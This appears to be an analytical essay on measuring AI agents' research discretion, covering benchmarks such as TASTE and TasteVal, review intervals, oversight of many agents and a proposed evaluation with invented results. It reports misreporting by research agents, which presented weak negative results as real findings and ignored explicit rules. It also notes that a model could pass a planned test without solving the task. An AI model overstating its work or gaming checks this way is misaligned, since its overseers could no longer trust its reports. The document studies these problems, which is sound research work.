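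The first is designing evaluations for METR's researchers. Newsroom America, summarising coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, gives two accounts of the results. One is that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. The other is that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", when models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". The second account quotes METR directly, so it is probably the better guide to the newest models. Both could be true if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being one its researchers would use. Either way, the models have improved. Designing a good evaluation is a substantial project, so any remaining weakness could be due to the task's length as much as the judgment it demands.

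In the second test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The best agents' time horizons now reach a working week, and a person can presumably read and score an argument in far less time, so length doesn't explain this result well. Matt Putz, who worked on the update with Kinniment and colleagues, expects trends on such hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

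*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Anthropic's test of research judgment, tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, each describing a problem that research might help with. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored the proposals for each prompt, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

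Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched another researcher's only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

The final benchmark contains 92 pairs in which one researcher, with strong confidence after discussion, scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference 77% of the time, though the scores for the two proposals may have come from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

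Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers most often, on 60% of pairs. With an uncertainty of about 10 percentage points either way, that is only narrowly better than chance. The other models Baig and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

These tasks are short, at about 20 minutes per pair of proposals, since the researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon was 11.3 hours by METR's standard method, should complete about 95% of 20-minute tasks if its success curve has the usual steepness, but it scored close to chance on TASTE. The researchers scored only 77%, so 95% would be an unfair target, but task length can't explain why the model did so much worse than they did.

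Part of the shortfall may come from models failing to follow an instruction, which they could do even without lacking research judgment. Under the rubric, people and models were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but models did so anyway. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, so it must have agreed on only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same prompt. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

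### When experiments provide feedback

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on a different part of research judgment, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. A model acting as the researcher describes each experiment in words. A second agent, always running on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. This keeps the researcher model's programming ability from affecting its score.

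The benchmark has eight tasks, whose details Jaffe and Sherburn keep private, but they published a similar task that they had not used. In it, the researcher has about five billion tokens (words or parts of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million for training a small model to predict new text as accurately as possible. The instructions fix the goal, the resources and the test of success but leave most of the method open.

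Each attempt can use 40 hours of computing on one H100 processor over at most 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same limits, and used the best human attempt for comparison. They then calculated

compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time

for reaching the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2.

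Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it used experiments more efficiently than the best experts. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months, so the models have improved more in how fast they reach good solutions than in how good those solutions are.

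They also still make poor judgments about evidence. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best human researchers began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and ignored later gains smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but none of the experts' solutions did either.

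The most relevant result comes from a smaller experiment on four of the tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the data that researchers normally use to check their progress, so models had to decide for themselves how to measure success. The tasks and the computing budget stayed the same.

| Model | Multiplier with scoring available | Multiplier with scoring withheld |
|---|---|---|
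| Claude Opus 5 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

Both models' multipliers fell by half or slightly more. In almost every run they built their own tests, but Opus 4.5 often took its test data from the material it was training on, and the results predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5 more often looked for public data similar to what it expected in the real test.

This experiment comes closest to changing discretion while holding everything else constant, but it included only four tasks, and neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts also had the scoring method, so the results don't show whether working without one hurts agents' performance more than people's. At the recent rate of progress, halving the multiplier would set models back by about three months, a real but fairly modest effect.

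### Why TASTE and TasteVal give different answers

Models do badly on TASTE and well on TasteVal. The newer models tested on TasteVal don't fully explain the difference, because Opus 5 was near chance on TASTE but roughly matched the best experts on the four TasteVal tasks in the table when scoring was available.

One reason is that models get quick feedback on TasteVal, where scoring usually takes less than ten minutes once an experiment has finished. A model that chooses a bad experiment loses some computing time, but it sees the poor result and can try something else. On TASTE, a model has to choose between proposals before anyone has carried them out, so research judgment is a larger part of what TASTE measures. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that their tasks are deliberately easy to verify and don't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving.

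The benchmarks also define success differently. TasteVal measures results, while TASTE measures agreement with experts. A model with better judgment than the experts might score low on TASTE because it preferred proposals they had underrated, but this is unlikely to explain current scores. Swapping the order of two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and the models most sensitive to the order tended to score worst. The order has no bearing on which proposal is better, so these changes are mistakes even if the experts are wrong.

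The benchmarks suggest that agents can make good choices when experiments soon correct their bad ones, and are much less reliable without that feedback. The benchmarks don't prove this, because they also differ in subject, kind of choice and scoring.

### Whole research projects

Real research often combines both kinds of judgment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper good enough for a top conference, with $3,000 for model use, additional credits for processors, and full access to a computer and the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

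Kirgis and colleagues used the authors as reviewers because ordinary peer review is unreliable. Two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The authors had already spent months on their questions, so they could examine an answer much more closely.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, so the initial ideas weren't the main problem. But they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings.

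The agents also responded badly to criticism. They had AI reviewers assess their drafts through dozens of revisions, and no review recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats when they needed to change the research design. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Nearly all the same problems appeared in a second test on one of the questions, which used GPT-5.6 Sol and different software.

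Many of these are failures of judgment about what counts as good evidence and when to start again. In other cases, the agents ignored explicit rules in the specification about the paper's length and how long to spend exploring.

The study also can't separate the effect of judgment from that of length. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, and the same success curve that predicts 95% success for GPT-5.6 Sol on 20-minute tasks predicts about 4% at that length. Someone who knew only how long the work takes a human would have expected both agents to fail. But they couldn't have predicted from length that, within each project, the engineering would succeed and the research decisions wouldn't. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study covered two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own methods.

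Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, gave an agent even more freedom and got a more favourable result. In all five runs, the agent chose its own question, researched it on a laptop and wrote a paper, with no research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the standard of a conference workshop, which is lower than that of a main conference.

The two studies are hard to compare because they used different reviewers. Fujimura's were AI systems that read only the finished papers. Greater freedom can also make a task easier, because an agent that chooses its own question can pick one it can answer, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to work on a question that someone else considered important. Fujimura's agent was not completely free, either. A person set the general area in a sentence or two, and during development, changes to those sentences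 coincided with large shifts in what the agent chose to study.

### Which results could length explain?

| Evidence | Does it compare different amounts of discretion? | Could length explain the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues' shortened issues | Partly; they mostly remove facts | Partly |
| OpenAI's success rates by type of work | Not clearly | Probably only part of the gap |
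| METR's evaluation designs | No | Yes |
| METR's philosophical arguments | No | Probably not |
| TASTE | No | No |
| TasteVal with scoring withheld | Yes, over the test of success | Probably not much |
| Kirgis and colleagues' research projects | No | Yes, for the rejections |

TASTE is the best evidence that something other than length limits agents, because agents fail at a task that takes a person about 20 minutes. But every pair in TASTE needs judgment, so it can't show whether success falls steadily as discretion increases. TasteVal does vary discretion by withholding the score, but it compares only two levels, and the effect is uncertain. To show that discretion predicts success, a study would have to compare several levels of discretion on tasks with measured human times.

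### How much judgment has acceleration needed?

Despite these weaknesses, AI may already be speeding up AI research considerably. METR used confidential company information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had access to data on training and internal models and interviewed staff, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

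Outsiders can't fully check this estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. The public case also relies heavily on an index of AI capability, which may measure progress on well-specified tests better than progress on open-ended research.

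If the estimate is right, a doubling doesn't require agents to have good judgment about what to study. In the earlier example of a ten-week project with one week of human choices, agents could double the project's speed just by cutting the other nine weeks to four. OpenAI's division of work between agents and people is consistent with this. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

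Better judgment about experiments could also have contributed to the acceleration at Anthropic. An agent that gets the same result from half the computing time has the same effect as twice as many processors, at least where experiments have to run one after another. The public evidence doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from better judgment and how much from doing specified work faster. Anthropic's internal models may also have better judgment than the public models tested on TASTE.

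Judgment would matter more for much larger accelerations, because the time people spend on decisions would become the main limit. Forecasts are already sensitive to judgment. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the estimated chance that improvements in research judgment alone would make AI progress keep speeding up rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the ability to choose worthwhile problems, which TasteVal doesn't measure, will improve as fast as the ability to design experiments. On TASTE, which comes closer to measuring the ability to choose problems, nearly every model still did no better than guessing in August 2026.

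## What changes when the worker is an AI agent?

Jaques designed his measures for people, who work at roughly similar speeds, do one thing at a time and can lose their jobs if the work goes badly. AI agents differ in all these ways, so a measure that suits a research engineer could fail for an agent doing the same work.

### Deadlines lose their meaning

The engineer who had seven months to find out whether small experiments predict large ones needed only 120 hours for the study. The challenge was to fit it around more urgent requests. A company that uses agents can avoid this conflict by having one copy work on the study while others handle the urgent requests. The lead might then allow three days instead of seven months. That would move the role from level II to level I, even though the agent would have just as much to decide.

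Epoch AI examined 7,524 accepted changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's accepted work would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. This finding is approximate because AI models estimated the times and some of the work may have begun on earlier days.

Agents will still have deadlines, because training runs take time and some questions need months of data. But the time allowed will mostly reflect waiting, which has little to do with how much judgment a task requires.

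*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with seven levels based on time scale, which look rather like Jaques's. The lowest is a single use of a tool, which takes seconds, and the highest is the goal, about a week away. Each level keeps a short file summarising the level below, sends instructions down and passes problems up. Even the week-long goal would fall within Jaques's level I, which extends to three months, so his boundaries between layers of work don't transfer to agents, even if the layers do.

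Nijkamp and colleagues also treat the interval between a person's checks as a variable, *A*. They compare it with *H*, how long an agent must keep working to reach its goal. When *A* is much shorter than *H*, they say the agent needs, among other things, a clock that restarts it, written records of the person's earlier decisions, and a list of decisions that only the person may make.

One test of this design had an agent reproduce a published result about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A person checked on it once a day for ten days. The model in charge woke 211 times, ran about 40 experiments and referred 25 matters to the person, nine of which only the person could decide. It was running for eight of the ten days and woke about 26 times per day over those eight days.

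The agent reproduced the result. It had considerable discretion over method, but someone else had chosen the question, and the expected answer was already in the original paper. Nijkamp and colleagues call this single campaign an existence proof.

### Counting unreviewed decisions

The review interval applies to agents better than the deadline does, because an agent's mistakes can also build up until someone notices them. But the same interval allows a fast agent to decide more than a slow one. If an agent makes *r* important decisions per hour and someone checks its work every *A* hours, the number it makes between checks is about

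*u* = *r* × *A*

until the task is finished. Suppose an agent investigates the unstable training in five hours and makes ten decisions that later work depends on, such as which causes to suspect. With an hourly check, about two of them go unreviewed at a time. If a new model does the same investigation in one hour, all ten go unreviewed, though the lead checks just as often.

A decision counts here if reversing it would mean redoing later work, so choosing a file name usually wouldn't count. Jaques's 1956 definition gives the gardener choosing street trees a longer time span than the emergency doctor. Counting decisions improves on this by giving the doctor the higher score.

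Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows that software can at least attempt to count the decisions in a task. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each of about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and credited each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The study doesn't measure how many decisions went unreviewed or how good they were.

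A high decision count means that more of the result depends on judgment nobody has checked. It doesn't mean the judgment was good, because an agent that chose badly and had to start again would make more decisions than one that found a direct route.

Errors can add up in unreviewed work. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* summarises a test in which models repeatedly changed a document and then reversed the change, which should have left the content intact. After 20 iterations with little checking, strong models had lost 19% to 34% of the content's accuracy. Microsoft describes the errors as sparse but consequential, so the losses probably came in jumps. Spread evenly, they would be only 1% to 2% per iteration, which a manager might miss as easily as one day of slightly slow invoice checking. The test used a simple scaffold, and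 Microsoft says that commercial systems can reduce the problem by verifying their work.

Agents can also review each other. In Nijkamp and colleagues' campaign, a separate AI session with no memory of the project carried out 30 reviews and made seven critical findings. One was that a model could pass a planned test without solving the task. These reviews helped, but they are not equivalent to human review. In Kirgis and colleagues' study of whole research projects, AI reviewers criticised dozens of drafts without getting the agents to change course. A log of which decisions went unreviewed should therefore distinguish review by a person from review by another AI system.

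### How long deployed agents work between prompts

Two large datasets measure the length of a turn, which begins with a user's prompt and ends when the agent stops. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from 25 minutes to 45. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covers 95 million GitHub Copilot turns from one week in June 2026. The median was 63 seconds and 90% of turns took less than about six and a half minutes, but a few extremely long turns raised the mean to over six and a half minutes.

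Counts of actions give a similar picture. Anthropic's study of expertise found about ten actions per prompt, and *TraceLab* (2026), a set of records from coding agents, averages about 11 tool uses per request. Much longer runs are possible. Choi (2026), in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, describes a deliberate stress test in which an agent started with an empty project and worked on building a design tool for about 25 hours without interruption.

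A turn can be longer or shorter than the interval between human reviews, because someone may watch the agent throughout a long turn or type "continue" after a short one without reading anything. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to approve fewer individual actions but monitor the work and step in when it goes wrong.

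Agents that run on a company's servers have a clearer review point. *AgentLogs* (2026) describes a developer giving such an agent an issue, which the agent works on alone until it opens or updates a pull request, a proposed change to the code. The dataset links 635,886 sessions to their pull request histories. Researchers could use it to measure how long the work waited for a person's first comment, which would be closer to a real review interval than any of the figures for turns.

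### Does a long interval show ability or trust?

Jaques's time span describes what a manager assigns, so it reflects the manager's trust as well as the worker's ability. With people, trust and ability tend to converge over time, as managers give bigger assignments to those who do well. An AI company can replace the model overnight without changing its permissions, so the gap between trust and ability can become much wider.

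Anthropic argues that users give its models less freedom than the models could handle. The longest turns grew steadily longer, without jumping when a new model came out, which suggests that growing trust or more ambitious requests played a part. They became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled. New users can therefore lower this measure of autonomy even if the model is no less capable.

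Anthropic also compares its longest turns, of about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks of nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the 42 minutes are how long the agent ran, while the five hours are how long the tasks would take a person. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would finish five hours of human work in an hour, so the longest turns may not be far below the model's limit.

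How much an agent does per prompt also depends on the user's expertise. In Anthropic's study of expertise, agents took about five actions per prompt for novices and about 12 for experts. After the researchers controlled for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, each step up the five-point expertise scale added only 9% more actions per prompt, or about 41% from bottom to top. Much of the difference therefore comes from what experts work on, but the same agent still does somewhat more per prompt for someone who knows the subject.

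A company needs to know both an agent's ability and its authority. To measure ability, an evaluator would have to give different agents the same freedom and compare the quality of their decisions. Records of deployed agents are still useful for measuring authority.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, list 11 characteristics of a task that matter when someone hands it over. They don't group them, but the characteristics fall roughly into three sets:

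| What it mainly affects | Characteristics |
|---|---|
| How much judgment the task needs | Uncertainty, constraints, verifiability, subjectivity |
| How much freedom is safe to give | Criticality, reversibility, sensitivity to context and private information |
| How much the task takes to do | Complexity, duration, cost, resources |

Duration is only one item on the list. Deleting a database, for example, needs little judgment if the instructions are clear, but a company may still require approval because nobody can undo it. A review interval can therefore be short because the task is dangerous, regardless of how open the task is or how capable the agent is.

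Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing a task until someone can verify each part precisely. This is sensible for safety, but they give open-ended research as an example of work that is hard to verify, and dividing it this way would leave much of the research judgment with whoever divides the task.

### Uneven ability

Jaques assumed that someone who can work at one level can also do the work at lower levels. A research director might be unable to operate a lathe, but a defender of Jaques could reply that the director only lacks training.

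An AI agent that passes a demanding test of judgment in one area may still fail at routine work in another, so assuming otherwise is riskier than it is with a human worker. OpenAI's agents succeeded much more often at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models, though monitoring arguably takes more judgment. In Microsoft's test, models reduced the accuracy of Python code by less than 1% but did far more damage to other documents.

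A single agent can also contain models of different abilities. In Nijkamp and colleagues' campaign, a weaker model ran 403 of the 438 worker sessions and a stronger one ran 35. Three worker sessions failed to find out why training a large model took 958 seconds per step. The model in charge then wrote six ranked hypotheses and issued new directions every half hour, and a worker cut the time to 180 seconds within one session. Later workers could follow the solution without the stronger model. This is one case without a control, but it shows how a task can stop requiring discretion once someone has written down how to do it.

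Evaluators should report an agent's results separately for each kind of work instead of assigning it a single level. They should also test easier tasks rather than assume that an agent that succeeds on harder ones can do them.

### Who answers for the results?

Jaques's method counts a long project as one task only for a person who is responsible for all of it, and an agent can't be responsible in the same way. It has no salary or career to lose, and if its work does harm, people will expect the company to explain.

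Tomašev and colleagues define delegation to include a transfer of responsibility and accountability, and propose substitutes for the pressures on a human worker. For instance, a system could record each agent's performance and automatically withdraw its permissions if its reputation fell. This would limit the damage from a bad agent even if the agent had no reason to care about its reputation.

The discretion a task demands doesn't depend on who is accountable for the result. The open-ended request about unstable training leaves the same choices to an agent as to a person. An evaluator can measure how well the agent makes those choices and name a person who remains accountable.

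Accountability may still affect how people use their judgment. A researcher who will have to defend a conclusion has a reason to check it again, or to tell the lead that the assignment is misguided. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents tend to carry out any instruction that doesn't trigger a safety rule, and may be reluctant to challenge a request. Measuring only whether agents complete their assignments would miss this weakness, because an agent could do well on an assignment it should have questioned.

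### Where one role ends

Unlike a research engineer, an agent may work as many copies at once. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured how many Codex agents people ran at once during a week in June 2026. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran more than one at a time. Within OpenAI, where staff have no usage limits, only 10.7% never ran more than one at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at some point. The most active 1% of OpenAI staff had about 71 hours of agent work done for them per day, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock.

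The review interval is harder to interpret when one supervisor oversees many agents. A supervisor who has an hour a day to check one agent's work can give each of 12 agents only five minutes. All 12 still have a review interval of one day, but the supervisor is much less likely to notice slightly poor judgment. Managers of people have the same problem, which Tomašev and colleagues discuss as "span of control". They say it is crucial to find out how many agents one expert can oversee reliably, and that the number will vary with the work.

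Using several copies of a model complicates the count of decisions. If five agents using the same model each choose the same faulty test, they repeat one error of judgment rather than make five independent ones. Anthropic notes that dividing work among helpers also tends to shorten turns, so an agent judged by turn length could seem less autonomous because it had more help.

An AI agent's role is best defined as an assignment with one goal, one set of permissions and one accountable person, and it includes every copy and helper working on that assignment. The model in charge of Nijkamp and colleagues' campaign lost or restarted its working memory 47 times and resumed from its files each time. By this definition, the campaign remained a single role, just as a job continues when one employee replaces another.

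### What survives

| Part of the human measures | For AI agents |
|---|---|
| Prescribed and discretionary work | Use unchanged |
| Who picks the problem, changes the plan and reviews the result | Use unchanged, as a measure of authority |
| How long slightly poor judgment can go unnoticed | Redefine as the number of unreviewed decisions that later work depends on, and report the review interval beside it |
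| The role | Redefine as an assignment with its permissions and all its copies |
| One level of ability per person | Redefine as a separate result for each kind of work |
| Responsibility for results | Assign to a named person |
| Target completion time | Drop |
| Boundaries at three months, one year and so on | Drop |
| Felt-fair pay | Drop |

The questions about who picks the problem and who changes the plan come from OPM's guide for research posts. They are easy to apply to AI agents because a company can answer them from its permissions and records without knowing the agent's abilities. The guide's scores for reputation and past contributions are less useful, since a new model may have no track record.

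Felt-fair pay has no obvious equivalent for AI agents. An agent receives no salary, and the price of running it depends mostly on computing costs and competition. Researchers therefore can't reproduce the main evidence for time span with agents. They would have to validate a measure of discretion another way, such as testing whether it predicts which assignments an agent will handle badly.

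## How could an evaluation measure discretion?

A measure of discretion would be useful if it predicted agent failures that the time a human needs for a task does not predict. To test this, an evaluator needs tasks that differ in how much they leave the agent to decide but are otherwise as similar as possible. The design below is an illustration with invented results, though researchers have already tried many of its parts separately.

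### One task in four versions

The evaluator writes four versions of each research task, all with the same data, code, background facts, budget and deadline. The versions differ only in which decisions the instructions leave to the agent.

| Level | What the instructions give | Example | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The method | "Run these five ablations and report which one removes the jumps in the loss" | Almost nothing |
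| 1 | The approach | "Use ablations to find out what causes the jumps" | Which experiments to run and how to interpret them |
| 2 | The question | "Find out why training is unstable" | The approach as well |
| 3 | The broad problem | "Our training runs are going badly. Work out what to do about it" | The question as well |

An attempt at any of the four versions succeeds if the team ends up with a sound basis for deciding what to change before the next run. The five ablations at level 0 therefore have to include the real cause. At level 3, graders have to accept a good answer to a question they didn't expect, such as evidence that the jumps are harmless and that slow data loading wastes far more computing time.

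A finished research project is a convenient starting point. The writer can take level 0 from its detailed methods, level 1 from its general approach, level 2 from its research question and level 3 from the problem that led to it.

The task writer should remove decisions from the instructions but keep the facts. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *AM-Bench*. They wrote 48 computer tasks, each in one complete and six incomplete versions, and ran agents on them 20,160 times. Agents succeeded 76.5% of the time with complete instructions. When the instructions omitted a restriction, such as a ban on certain data sources, agents still finished the work 77.5% of the time but never succeeded, because the scoring program enforced the missing restriction. Those versions tested whether agents could guess an existing rule, which isn't a test of judgment.

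*Memphis* (2026), a simulation in which an agent arranges to have lamps made, shows how easily a score can mix knowledge of facts with judgment. A hint about where to buy parts, who could wire them and which stands worked well raised one agent's average from 1.0 lamp per trial to 9.2. Most of the hint was factual. But without it, the agent also showed poor judgment, turning down folding stands after comparing their price with that of an electrical part instead of with the budget. The averages can't show how much of the improvement came from supplying facts and how much from preventing errors of judgment.

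Cutting too much can also create a different task. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to find all users aged 18 to 34. Without the ages, it becomes a clear request to find all users. The researchers ran agents on 233 shortened versions of 13 office tasks and classified 18 of the versions as new tasks. The risk is greatest at level 3, so graders should confirm that a good answer to the level 2 question would also be a good answer at level 3.

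### Rating and timing each version

Raters should score each version of a task from 0 to 3 on how much it leaves open, because the task writer's opinion isn't enough. They shouldn't know the intended level, how long the task takes humans, or any agent's results. They could use a rubric adapted from the US government's guide for research positions. No rater should see two versions of the same task, because comparing them would reveal the intended order.

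The evaluator should also report how well the raters agree. One common statistic, weighted kappa, is

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between raters) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Suppose two raters differ by one level on 30% of versions and agree on the rest, so the average squared difference is 0.3. If both use the four levels equally often, chance alone would give 2.5, so κ is 0.88. That is high, but raters can easily agree on versions that were written to be different. They should also score ordinary assignments from a research laboratory, which would include more borderline cases.

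A language model could rate many more assignments once its ratings had been checked against people's. Wang and colleagues checked a model this way when they used it to sort benchmark tasks by kind of work. On a sample of 90, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time. The amount of discretion in a task is probably harder to judge than the kind of work it involves.

A version can also leave less to decide than its wording suggests. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave AI agents recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose their own experiments. One paper included an argument that its method was correct. Four models, each working once alone and once as a team, all listed a check of that argument first. If human experts given a level 2 version also all start the same way, the evaluator should question that rating.

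The evaluator then has to time human experts on every version. No expert can do two versions of the same task, since the first would reveal much of the answer to the second. Four timings per version therefore require 16 experts per task.

Open-ended work has no obvious finishing point, so the experts should submit drafts as they go. The human time is the working time up to the first draft that graders consider good enough. The evaluator should also report how many experts never produce one. If only the fastest people succeed at level 3, the average of their times will understate the task's length.

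### A model with two factors

METR's curve predicts success from human time alone. The evaluator can add the level of discretion:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* · log₂(*h*) − *c* · *L*

Here *p* is the probability of success, *h* is the human time in hours and *L* is the level from 0 to 3. The coefficient *b* is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length, and *c* is how much they fall for each extra level at the same length.

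Suppose the best fit for an agent is *a* = 3.6, *b* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.9. For an eight-hour task, log₂(*h*) is 3. At level 2 the log-odds are 3.6 − 1.8 − 1.8 = 0, so the agent should succeed half the time.

| Level | Log-odds on an eight-hour task | Success rate on an eight-hour task | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 86% | 64 hours |
| 1 | 0.9 | 71% | 23 hours |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 8 hours |
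| 3 | −0.9 | 29% | 2.8 hours |

Dividing *c* by *b* gives 1.5, so one more level of discretion lowers this agent's chance of success as much as 1.5 doublings of length. The agent should complete a 64-hour list of experiments about as often as a three-hour task that comes with only a broad problem. A single time horizon for this agent would depend heavily on the mix of discretion levels in the test suite.

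If *c* is close to zero, length is enough. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) found a result consistent with this for agents that operate software through its graphical interface. In 1,859 matched pairs, agents succeeded 655 times with concise instructions, which left them to choose the route, and 639 times with detailed ones, a difference well within the margin of error. But both sets of instructions specified the goal, so the result may not extend to levels 2 and 3.

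The formula assumes that every step between levels reduces performance by the same amount, which the evaluator should check by estimating each step separately. If the three reductions are 0.2, 0.3 and 2.2, the average is still 0.9, but the agent's main weakness is choosing what to study.

Each agent also needs its own *c*. Of the five models that Huang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with complete instructions, but their average success rates over the six incomplete versions ranked fourth and fifth.

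### Vaguer tasks also take people longer

The main difficulty with this design is that people need more time when they have to find a method as well as carry it out. Suppose a task takes people eight hours at level 0 and 32 hours at level 3. With the invented values, the agent's success rate falls from 86% to 11%. But if discretion had no effect of its own (*c* = 0), the extra length would still lower the success rate to 65%. A fall in success from one version to the next therefore doesn't by itself show that discretion has a separate effect.

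The extra time people need for vaguer tasks may fully predict how much worse agents do on them. If so, evaluators could keep measuring length alone, provided they timed people on the same vague instructions that the agent received.

To separate the two factors, the suite needs short tasks with a lot of discretion and long tasks with very little. Suppose instead that every task took people 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours at levels 0 to 3. The level would always equal log₂(*h*) − 1, and with the invented values the formula would reduce to

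ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 4.5 − 1.5 · log₂(*h*)

Length alone would then predict success perfectly, and no number of extra runs could reveal that *c* was 0.9. Crossing the factors avoids this:

| | About 2 hours | About 32 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Repeat a run with one listed change and compare the results: 95% | Carry out and check a long list of experiments: 65% |
| Level 3 | Read a run's logs and decide whether to do anything: 57% | Work out how to improve the team's training runs: 11% |

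The percentages are success rates calculated from the invented values. Comparing the rows shows the effect of discretion at the same length, and comparing the columns shows the effect of length at the same level of discretion. If *c* were zero, both rows would show 95% and 65%. The evaluator writes every underlying task at all four levels, so differences between subjects can't explain the result.

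Inaccurate timings can make discretion look more important than it is. Suppose individual timings are as noisy as METR's, human time doubles with each level of discretion, and lengths within a level typically vary by two doublings. With one timing per version, the model would estimate *c* at about 0.17 if its true value were zero, because the level would partly correct for errors in the measured hours. Four timings per version would reduce this false effect to about 0.05.

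### Grading without an answer key

A program could grade most level 0 work, but at level 3 nobody can list the acceptable answers in advance. The same graders should still assess all four levels, without knowing which version the agent received, because grading errors distort the comparison. If graders failed 20% of successful attempts and passed 20% of unsuccessful ones, true success rates of 86% and 29% would appear as about 71% and 37%, and the estimate of *c* would fall from 0.9 to about 0.5.

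Panels of experts can judge almost any kind of work, but they often disagree. In TASTE, researchers' agreement rose well above chance only after they discussed the proposals and Baig and colleagues discarded the doubtful cases. An evaluation of agents couldn't discard difficult cases so freely. Scoring and discussing each short proposal took about 40 minutes of researchers' time in total, and judging a full research report would take much longer.

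Submitting agents' papers to a conference would leave the grading to its reviewers, but their decisions are inconsistent, and a developer can submit many papers and announce only those accepted. Kirgis and colleagues instead had the original researchers grade the agents' papers. These researchers were better informed than conference reviewers, but each review took days.

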